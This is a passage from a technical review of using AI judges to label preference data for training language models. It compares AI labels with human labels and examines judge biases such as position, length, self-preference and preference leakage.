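A single overall judgement doesn't show which qualities decided it. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, asked GPT-4 to score answers separately for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They collected 63,967 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 received a description of what each score from 1 to 5 meant, saw all four answers together, and gave a reason for each score. This produced just over a million scores for about 256,000 answers. Comparing the answers' average scores across the four qualities gives preference labels, and the dataset contains about 340,000 pairs.

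Cui and colleagues showed GPT-4 the answers together to keep its standards consistent. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows that ratings of single answers can be unstable. When judges rated the same answer ten times, at least one in five ratings differed from the most common rating. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, so many pairs were tied.

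*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) still uses UltraFeedback, training reward models jointly on its attribute scores and ordinary pairwise labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on a version of UltraFeedback averaged 68.8% on seven tests, while one trained on 100,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena averaged 61.7%. But the model trained on human votes scored higher on the test of predicting human preferences, 69.4% to 64.4%. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the labels may not explain either gap.

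A judge's overall impression can influence all of its separate scores, so they may not be independent measurements. Psychologists call this the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports it in the scores that both AI judges and trained human raters gave for traits of student essays. On each of the two sets of essays, no AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human raters.

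*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied why AI judges disagree by having 21 of them compare 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity and level of detail. In one case, 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which home-workout plan was better, although all 19 agreed on which was more specific. Across the dataset, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This figure excludes two judges that were strongly affected by the order of the answers.

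So judges often identify the same differences but weigh them differently. Agreement about facts was lower than the high average, though. Judges who chose different winners agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%.

Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute comparisons and used reference labels to learn new weights for combining them. Average agreement with held-out reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. Part of the gain came from one dataset with unusually clear differences in style, but the improvement was still four points without it. In tests on four judges, 256 labels from each data source were enough to improve all four. A developer who wants an AI judge to reflect a particular group's priorities may therefore need only a few hundred labels from that group for each kind of data.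 The study did not test this use directly, because its reference labels were a mixture of human preferences, AI preferences and benchmark answers.

### Rubrics written for each prompt

A constitution applies the same principles to every prompt, but the criteria for a good medical answer have little to do with those for a good poem. A rubric is a list of criteria, often written for one prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object, except that a constitution is set before anyone has seen the prompt and a rubric is adapted to it.

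Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and mark each as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. In one version of their method, these categories carry weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An AI judge checks each criterion, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and an answer meets all but the important one, it scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76. Comparing two answers' scores gives a preference label, though Gunjal and colleagues used the scores directly as rewards.

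In another version, which did better overall, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues used this version to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical conversations, and tested it on HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 34.8% when trained with human-written rubrics. It scored 32.0% with AI-written rubrics, or 35.9% if the AI model writing them was given a reference answer. Training on ratings given without any rubric or reference answer led to a score of 23.9%. The test may favor the rubric methods, because it also graded answers against rubrics.

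The gap between human and AI rubrics can be much larger. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Human annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. AI judges reached about 58% accuracy with rubrics they wrote themselves, and using the human rubrics raised accuracy by about 27 points. The AI-written rubrics tended to miss requirements that the prompt only implied, such as rest stops on a walking tour for elderly visitors.

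The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prompts, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that mislead judges. But even on ordinary tests, a poor rubric can be worse than none. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a judge averaged 87.0% on three general benchmarks without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself.

People can also edit rubrics that a model has drafted. *RUBAS* (2026), a project on training safer AI agents, compared a human-revised rubric with versions from three AI models on 200 training examples. The scores followed broadly similar patterns, but the human-revised rubric was generally stricter, mainly because the revisions tightened vague or overly lenient criteria.

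Experts can also write all the criteria and have an AI judge apply them. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run of this kind, with 402 prompts and an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria per prompt. The judge could reuse these criteria for every new answer during training.

### Panels of judges

Because judges make mistakes, developers sometimes combine the votes of several. If each judge is right more often than wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. In most of the tests, the models judged how two statements relate, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other, and the majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer.

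The models tended to make the same mistakes. On the main test, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into an equivalent number of independent votes with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With k = 9 and r = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. If the correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could never raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6. Kohli used the same method to estimate that ten human annotators were equivalent to four to six independent votes, depending on the dataset.

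On the main test, even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Using models from different developers did not prevent correlated errors, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from two companies. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning made their errors slightly more correlated.

Kohli also tested the panel on 1,000 preference pairs from RewardBench, where it was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge. On the main test, the panel scored 72.0%, almost the same as the best judge and well above the judges' average of 67.5%. A panel can therefore help a developer who doesn't have the trusted labels needed to find out which judge is best.

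Two studies found little benefit from combining several AI judgments. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the median score of three or four judges did not reliably beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), taking five votes instead of one from a small Qwen model raised its accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

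Asking each judge a different question may add more information than repeating the same one. Bai and colleagues found that drawing from 16 principles made their reward model more robust than using one principle for every label, though they assessed this only qualitatively. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* gives each judge its own rubric and trains a small model to combine their scores, but its preference labels were synthetic, generated by imitating different personas.

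### Where the human contribution went

People still shape AI labels, but they do much of the work before the judge sees a pair, partly by writing the constitution, rubric or preamble. Anthropic's researchers described how they chose the 16 principles as fairly ad hoc, and recommended that a larger group of stakeholders redevelop them for future use. The principles are short enough for an outsider to read and criticise, whereas nobody can read 100,000 labels and summarise which qualities they favour. But a written standard still leaves a lot to the judge. For example, a rubric may include both accuracy and empathy without specifying which matters more when they conflict.

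The judge interprets words like "wise" and "polite" using what it learned from its training text, most of it written by people. In the main version of Constitutional AI, the judge was a pretrained model with no preference training, so its interpretation came from that text and a few worked examples in the prompt.

Other judges have also learned from human preference labels. The assistant that wrote the critiques for Constitutional AI had gone through RLHF, and so had the GPT-4 model that Cui and colleagues used for UltraFeedback. Their labels therefore partly reflect the judgements of earlier annotators, whom the developer using the judge may never have selected or instructed. Lee and colleagues used a PaLM 2 model without such training, but they used human labels to find the best prompts.

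Training a reward model on AI labels is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. Lee and colleagues used preference labels from PaLM 2 Large to train a reward model built from the smallest PaLM 2. More AI labels can make the reward model match the labeling model more closely, but they cannot correct mistakes that the labeling model makes consistently.

Distillation can improve a policy even when the judge is no more capable than the policy, because a model may recognise a bad answer more reliably than it avoids writing one. For example, the assistant that recommended a wifi-hacking app could explain what was wrong with its answer, but only after the researchers asked it to look for harm.

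## Do AI labels work as well as human labels?

The most direct way to compare AI and human labels is to train two policies on the same pairs, one with each kind of label, and ask people which policy's answers they prefer. Lee and colleagues ran this test in 2023. People liked the two policies' answers about equally for summaries and helpful conversation, and the policy trained on AI labels gave fewer harmful answers. There is much less evidence for other tasks.

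### The 2023 comparison

Lee and colleagues started with three sets of human labels: 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, and more than 40,000 comparisons each for helpful and harmless dialogue. PaLM 2 Large relabelled the same pairs. For each task, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, both from PaLM 2 Extra-Small. They then trained a policy of that size with each reward model. New human raters ranked the policies' answers by quality, except in the harmlessness task, where they marked each answer as harmful or harmless.

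Raters tend to prefer longer answers. Summaries averaged 164 characters for the AI-label policy, 161 for the human-label policy and 132 for the starting model. Lee and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices to estimate what the results would have been if lengths had been equal.

| Result | As measured | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI labels beat starting model | 71% | 59% |
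| Summaries: human labels beat starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels beat starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human labels beat starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI labels beat human labels | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers, starting model | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers, human labels | 76% | 78% |
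| Harmless answers, AI labels | 88% | 91% |

The differences between AI and human labels on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, but small differences could have gone undetected. In a related experiment, a gap of three percentage points was also not significant (p = 0.07). The results are therefore stronger evidence that AI labels are not much worse on these tasks than that the two are exactly equal.

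The harmlessness gap was statistically significant. Noise in the crowd workers' labels may explain it, but the experiment did not test this. The raters marked answers only as harmful or harmless, so an evasive answer could get the better rating. The result therefore does not show which policy handled sensitive questions more usefully.

The experiment did not perfectly isolate the effect of the labels. For summaries, the human-label reward model started from the ordinary PaLM 2 Extra-Small, and the AI-label one started from a version already fine-tuned on Reddit summaries. Each model was about one percentage point more accurate with its own starting point than with the other's. Lee and colleagues also used an AI judge, along with their own inspection, to choose which saved version of each policy to evaluate, so the human-label policies benefited from some AI judgement too.

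The researchers read the summaries and noticed that the human-label policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as an age the post never mentioned, while the AI-label policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. Blind ratings of 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference between the two policies. The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but after they corrected for length, neither kind of label produced a meaningful improvement over the starting model.

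### Less accurate reward models, equally good policies

The reward models trained on human labels predicted unseen human choices better than those trained on AI labels. Their pairwise accuracy was 79.3% against 74.2% for summaries, 76.0% against 67.8% for helpfulness, and 72.1% against 69.7% for harmlessness. Yet the policies trained with AI labels tied with the human-label policies on summaries and helpfulness, and beat them on harmlessness.

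This may be partly because the accuracy test favoured human labels. The held-out labels came from the same data collection as the human training labels, so a reward model could raise its accuracy by learning those annotators' habits, which the people who later rated the policies may not have shared.

This cannot explain a second result, because both reward models were trained on AI labels. In the prompt comparison described earlier, people preferred the policy trained on the better prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length. Yet its reward model was 74.2% accurate, compared with 77.9% for the weaker prompt's. The preferred policy therefore came from the prompt that agreed more with human labels, but from the less accurate reward model.

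Lee and colleagues conclude that accuracy may not reflect how useful a reward model is for training, though another training run might have given a different result. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a project on choosing which answers to label, reports a similar reversal in early experiments. Policies trained on labels from a Skywork reward model were much worse than those trained on labels from a large Qwen judge, although the Skywork model had scored higher on the benchmark RewardBench 2.

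Another reason for caution about the tie with human labels is that very different AI labels can produce nearly the same win rate. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the judge. Its labels matched human ones far less often than PaLM 2 Large's, and the resulting reward model was only 66.4% accurate. The policy still beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% using the larger judge, and both figures were 59% after correction for length. Similar win rates against the starting model are therefore weak evidence that human and AI labels are equally good, and a direct comparison between the policies trained on them is more informative.

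### Would imitation have worked as well?

Lee's policies improved on their starting model, but imitating better answers might also have improved that model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested this possibility in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. They noted that many open models learned first from demonstrations written by GPT-3.5 and then from preference labels from GPT-4, a stronger model, so the second stage might help mainly because it brings in GPT-4.

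They used about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. They trained each base model in three ways:

1. **Weak demonstrations.** The model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts.
2. **Weak demonstrations and strong labels.** The model imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For the other 90%, GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5's answer with the model's own, and the researchers trained on these labels with DPO.
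3. **Strong demonstrations.** The model imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and received no preference labels.

GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older GPT-3 model. Adding GPT-4's labels to GPT-3.5's demonstrations often raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points, although Llama 7B gained much less. But training on GPT-4's demonstrations alone matched or beat this result for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. Experiments with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

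GPT-4 used the same prompt to label the training pairs and to judge the final answers, which should have favoured preference training. That makes the success of plain imitation more striking. The results therefore measure GPT-4's preferences. They also come from models that are now several generations old.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few good answers. They illustrated this with a simulation in which a teacher and a student chose among 100 actions. The teacher usually chose actions around the 80th percentile of quality, and the student around the 40th. Learning from 500,000 of the teacher's actions gave a better policy than learning from preferences over 500,000 pairs of the student's actions. The preference labels were all correct, but they only showed which of two mostly mediocre actions was better.

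The model being trained also mattered, and better preference data did not make up for a weaker base model. Mistral 7B won 71.1% of comparisons after training on pairs built with its own answers and 68.5% with pairs built from Llama 7B's. Llama 7B won 45.0% with its own pairs and only 47.6% with Mistral's.

Sharma and colleagues did not train any policy on human labels, so their findings do not contradict the tie that Lee and colleagues found between human and AI labels. Sharma and colleagues also warn against concluding that imitation could replace human feedback, because people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. The same is not necessarily true of an AI model, which may need more computation to compare two long answers than to write one.

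Lee and colleagues' results partly answer the objection that AI feedback works only because the judge is stronger than the policy. The small judge described above was the same size as the policy, and its labels still helped. In another experiment, on helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model as the starting policy. It scored answers directly during training, without a reward model, and people preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time.

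But this does not rule out Sharma's explanation for summaries. The starting model had learned from summaries written by Reddit users, and raters preferred the AI-label policy's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79% of the time, so the demonstrations were fairly weak by the raters' standards. A stricter test would first train the model to imitate PaLM 2 Large's summaries and then measure how much preference labels add. This concern applies equally to both label sources, because the human-label policy started from the same weak demonstrations.

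### Later comparisons on the same pairs

Tao and Li (2024) later tested whether a much smaller model could label preferences well after training on human labels. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, they trained a model with only 125 million parameters on part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, then used it to label the remaining pairs. Policies trained on its labels matched or beat policies trained on the original human labels for the same pairs, and its labels sometimes worked better than GPT-4's.

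Tao and Li judged the policies with a separate reward model and with GPT-4. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 preferred each kind of policy about half the time. Tao and Li also report that when the small model's label differed from the human label, the model had chosen the better answer in nearly half of cases, so neither source was clearly more reliable where they disagreed.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić extended this approach in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). They trained small labellers on 30% of the human labels in each dataset and compared human with AI labels on the remaining 70%. They also tried giving more weight to pairs on which the labeller was confident. Across all their experiments, these weighted AI labels did about 5% better than human labels, measured by how often a reward model scored the trained policy's answer above that of a model trained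 only to imitate.

But this measure may be a poor guide to label quality. On HH-RLHF, labellers trained by Tao and Li's method matched held-out human choices only about 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A 14-billion-parameter policy trained on such labels scored 81.4%, while one trained on human labels scored 78.8%. A 13-billion-parameter policy scored 56.7% with such labels and 56.9% with human labels. Labels this close to random are unlikely to explain these scores.

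The policies also had different starting points, because each was first trained to imitate the preferred answers in its own set of labels. Improvements over this imitation stage may not be comparable between the two kinds of label. Afzali and colleagues ran each experiment only once. The human labels had no confidence weights, so the weighting may account for some of the advantage.

The results also varied by task. On Reddit summaries, the AI labels without confidence weights did 3.5 to 6.5 percentage points worse than human labels for the 13-billion-parameter policy under all three training methods.

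*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) looked only at pairs where human labels and an automatic quality score disagreed. Training on the score's choices gave better results than training on the human choices. Together, these studies suggest that replacing existing crowd-worker labels need not make a model worse on the usual automatic tests. They do not show that people would prefer the resulting models. Tao and Li's labellers, like Afzali's, also still depended on thousands of human labels.

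### Tasks that need expertise

For specialised work, most available comparisons measure whether an AI judge agrees with experts, but do not train policies on both kinds of label. Results depend heavily on the judge's task.

*PRBench* (2025) had AI judges and pairs of experts check answers to 101 professional tasks against written criteria. The AI model o4-mini agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.603 compared with 0.589 between experts. But experts had already decided what a good answer should contain, so the judge only had to mark whether each criterion was met.

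AI grading did much worse on a Polish legal exam. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked written answers by several AI models, using the evaluation criteria and a correct legal analysis. Its marks for the best and worst answers differed by only five points, while the human examiners scored GPT-4.1's answer 29 points above that of Bielik, a weaker model. GPT-4o gave high marks for logic and use of the law, and overlooked many errors the examiners had identified. Such broad qualities may be harder to judge than PRBench's separate criteria, though GPT-4o is also an old model now. In medicine, *Med-RewardBench* (2025) found only moderate agreement between AI judges and clinicians on answers to questions involving images.

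In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a more recent judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts about research reports 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The test covered only ten pairs of reports and 50 expert judgements, and the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's agreement rate was 54% to 80%.

Expert labels can be difficult to learn from too. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, and the best model predicted about 61% of held-out preferences. An AI judge could match that accuracy and still be unreliable at identifying good science.

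### Other languages

In *TaP* (2025), a study of Chinese answers, AI judges agreed well with people. Three native speakers, all PhD students, labelled 300 pairs. They agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and with the AI judges close to or above 80% of the time. The study did not train a matching policy on human labels for comparison. Three students also cannot represent the range of preferences among Chinese speakers, and a result for Chinese is weak evidence about languages with much less training text.

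*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) suggests that AI labels may match human labels more often when the choice is clearer. Three AI judges compared corrections to ungrammatical writing, and four people then judged 50 pairs on which the AI judges were unanimous and 50 on which they split. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the unanimous pairs and 38% of the split ones. Where they did, the AI label matched their consensus on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones, though these two figures cover only about 31 and 19 pairs.

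### Contested values

Researchers disagree about how well AI judges handle subjective questions. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that well-prompted judges agree with people at least as much as people agree with one another. In one of those studies, GPT-4 agreed with the human consensus on chatbot answers more often than individual people did. Agreement with the consensus is a useful test when most people want roughly the same thing, but it leaves out minority preferences.

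*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with people less on subjective questions than on factual ones. The same five AI judges and three people rated the same items on each measure. On a factual measure of cultural knowledge, agreement between the AI judges and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two subjective measures, it was 58% and 66% as high. The subjective disagreements involved matters such as access to healthcare and emotional framing.

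Figures from *Skywork-Reward-V2* also show a larger gap between AI and human judges on subjective tasks. AI judges alone matched the project's gold labels 75% of the time on objective tasks and 63% on subjective ones. People without AI tools matched them 81% and 76% of the time.

Preference training may make models worse at judging what some groups prefer. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) examined the internal activity of models as they read answers that people from different countries and age groups had preferred or rejected. In a pretrained model, average activity differed clearly between preferred and rejected answers. After fine-tuning and preference training, this difference was much smaller or absent. On standard preference datasets, training made the difference larger.

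Galatolo and Beloucif infer that models trained on mainstream preferences are poor judges for other groups. Their evidence is indirect, since a weaker average difference in internal activity does not prove that a model will choose the wrong answer. When they asked models to label pairs directly, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model matched 71.2% of UltraFeedback's labels, which came from GPT-4, but only 47.2% of the human labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. PaLM 2 Large had matched about 70% of human labels from that data, so Qwen's low score may reflect its smaller size or its prompt.

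### Where parity has been shown

The strongest evidence that AI labels work as well as human labels comes from summaries of Reddit posts and helpful English conversation. For each task, people compared policies trained on the same pairs, one with each kind of label. On harmlessness, AI labels did better than the dataset's human labels on the one measure raters used. These experiments compared PaLM 2 models with particular groups of annotators, and carefully chosen experts might have provided better labels.

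For professional work, research reports and Chinese conversation, the evidence that AI labels work as well as human labels is that AI judges agree with people. It is still an assumption that this agreement leads to equally good policies, and the reversals in reward-model accuracy are a reason not to take it for granted. On contested values, AI judges often don't even agree with people.

General statements about AI feedback can overstate how broadly it matches human feedback. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues (2026) still cites Lee's experiments for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. Other studies show that AI feedback improves a model, but this does not establish parity with human feedback. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), for example, people preferred a policy trained with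 AI rewards to its base model in 50.7% of comparisons and the base model in 8.7%, with the rest ties. The experiment did not include a policy trained on human labels, so it could not show which source of feedback was better.

Lee and colleagues still recommend treating labels from carefully trained human experts as the gold standard for high-stakes uses such as medicine, law and employment.

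## What errors do AI labels pass on?

An AI judge makes both random and systematic mistakes. Adding labels reduces the effect of the random ones, but the reward model also learns the systematic ones more precisely.

### Random and systematic error

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time. If a judge has the same preferences but flips one label in five at random, A wins 56% of the labels. A's lead is smaller, but more labels still make it clearer.

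Now suppose an AI judge prefers A only 45% of the time. A hundred human labels would give an estimate of about 0.60, with a standard error of 0.049. A million AI labels would give about 0.45, with a standard error of 0.0005. The second estimate is about a hundred times more precise, but it puts the answers in the wrong order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A should score 0.41 above B according to the human labels and 0.20 below B according to the AI labels. A policy trained on the AI labels would learn to give B more often.

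In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe this as two different preference probabilities for the same pair, one for people and one for the judge. They warn that adding a few human labels to a large AI-labelled dataset does not generally remove the bias. In the example above, adding the hundred human labels to the million AI labels would move the average only from 0.45 to 0.450015.

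A reward model generalises from its training pairs to new answers, so a judge's mistakes do the most damage when they correlate with a feature the reward model can detect, such as answer length.

### Position

Many AI judges have a position bias, favouring either the first answer or the second. A reward model scores one answer at a time, without information about the order, so it cannot learn this bias directly. If the developer randomises the order, position bias behaves like random error. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B in 60% of comparisons, and a judge picks the second answer regardless of content in 30% of pairs and otherwise agrees with people. With random ordering, the judge prefers A in 57% of comparisons. If A always comes first, that falls to 42%, and the reward model learns to score B above A. This could happen if a developer always listed a new model's answers second.

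*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. The researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert human judgements, the gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a gap of 12.5 points. Newer models were not always better. The gap was 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.3 for GPT-5.4, though the researchers had switched off the built-in reasoning of GPT-5.4 and several other models.

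The two most biased judges were also among the most consistent, so getting the same verdict twice is no evidence that the verdict is right. When the researchers repeated the same comparisons, Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.988, where 1 is perfect.

Position bias also depends on the task. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), it is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Norman and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed GPT-4o-mini's verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and on 38.0% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder test of correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

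Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that the model had a very strong position bias when comparing summaries. In 908 pairs, its verdict depended on the order of the summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in only one. A developer therefore needs to measure a judge's position bias on the kind of data it will label.

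### Length and style

Length is a property of the answer itself, so a reward model can learn to favour longer answers and a policy can learn to write them. In research from 2023, length had a large influence on AI judges, but Norman and colleagues found almost no influence in 2026. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

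These figures are low enough to need some caution, because people often prefer longer answers and a judge that agreed with people should show some correlation with length. Norman and colleagues used one prompt and one measure of the effect, and they say their result does not show that the problem has gone away in general. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) did find differences between judges, with three of the four it compared showing length-related bias and the fourth, a Skywork model, showing none.

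According to the same study, a judge's accuracy against human labels can hide such differences. Suppose two judges each match human labels 75% of the time, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes them only when the better answer is shorter. A reward model trained on the second judge's labels would learn that longer answers are better.

Judges may also favour familiar writing. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that they prefer text they find easy to predict, even over factually better text. Judges that score answers one at a time also tend to score answers lower in languages with little training text. More generally, superficial text that adds nothing to an answer can fool a judge.

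### The judge's own writing

Several studies have found that AI judges prefer their own answers to those of other models. Bias is hard to measure from this preference alone because the judge's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the judge's scores for its own answers with gold judgements of the same answers, and counts only the difference as bias.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identified another problem with measuring self-preference. A judge that answered a question badly probably finds the question hard, so it may misjudge anyone's answer to it. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that the judge would vote for its own answer anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that had also lost to the rival, and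 measured the probability again. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second.

This check removed much of the apparent bias. On the general instructions in AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 7B voted for its own worse answers with an average probability of 37.6%, but the excess was only 4.9 percentage points. The three smallest Qwen models showed no excess, while the 32-billion-parameter one showed 11.9 points. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, had the largest excess in this group, at 22.9 points. When Roytburg and colleagues applied the check to four earlier studies, about half of the reported effects remained statistically significant.

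Some judges have the opposite bias and favour other models' answers over their own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (April 2026) reports a score of −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a scale where zero is neutral and negative values indicate this opposite bias. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.024 and Grok 4 Fast 0.035. The quality of a model's own answers did not significantly predict its bias, so choosing the most capable model as the judge does not ensure neutrality.

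Self-preference matters most for datasets that compare answers from different models, such as UltraFeedback. If the same policy wrote both answers, the judge can't favour its own answer over another model's, though it may still prefer the one closer to its own style. Stopping judges from scoring their own answers may not be enough to prevent bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies panels with this rule, cites earlier evidence that judges favour models from the same family.

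### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model judging a policy is related to the one that produced the policy's training data.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to the same 30,000 prompts. A separate copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, was then trained on each set of answers, which produced three "students", each with a different teacher. The same was done with Qwen 2.5 14B. The teachers then judged the students' answers against each other on 1,305 questions from two standard tests.

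For each pair of students, Li and colleagues compared the win rate that a student received from its own teacher with the win rate it received from the other student's teacher:

excess = (own teacher's win rate − average of the two win rates) / average of the two win rates

The leakage score averages this excess over the two students. It is zero if neither teacher favours its own student, and 20% if each teacher gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other student 40%.

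Leakage was large for two pairs of judges and almost absent for the third. With Mistral students, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The Qwen students showed the same pattern.

Li and colleagues then varied the connection between judge and training data, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Where the training data came from | Leakage score |
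|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, for the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, for different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote the answers | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but a different series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only labelled pairs of answers | 5.2% |

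The last row is closest to the AI labelling described in this report. The students in that experiment first imitated human-written answers and then trained on the judge's labels with DPO. Leakage was much weaker than when the judge wrote the text, probably because the students learned which answer won but had none of the judge's wording to copy. Li and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning against a reward model, which can move a policy much further towards whatever the labels favour.

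Much of the leakage appears to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart identified which one had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

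Leakage makes a model look better than it is, which is a problem for much of the research on AI labels. Sharma and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4 both to label training pairs and to judge the finished models. Human raters or an unrelated judge would give a more trustworthy result. An unrelated judge can also be biased, but its biases are less likely to match those in the training data.

### Values inherited from the base model

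A reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it is built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

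They then looked at two groups of words that psychologists use to study values. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "freedom", and communion words concern relationships, such as "love" and "family". The Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers from a Gemma-based model included five communion words and no agency words, while those from a Llama-based model included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

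The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, before any reward model training. To see how much preference labels could change it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 labels, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training, but no further. Training raised the Gemma-based model's score for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based model's score for words such as "families".

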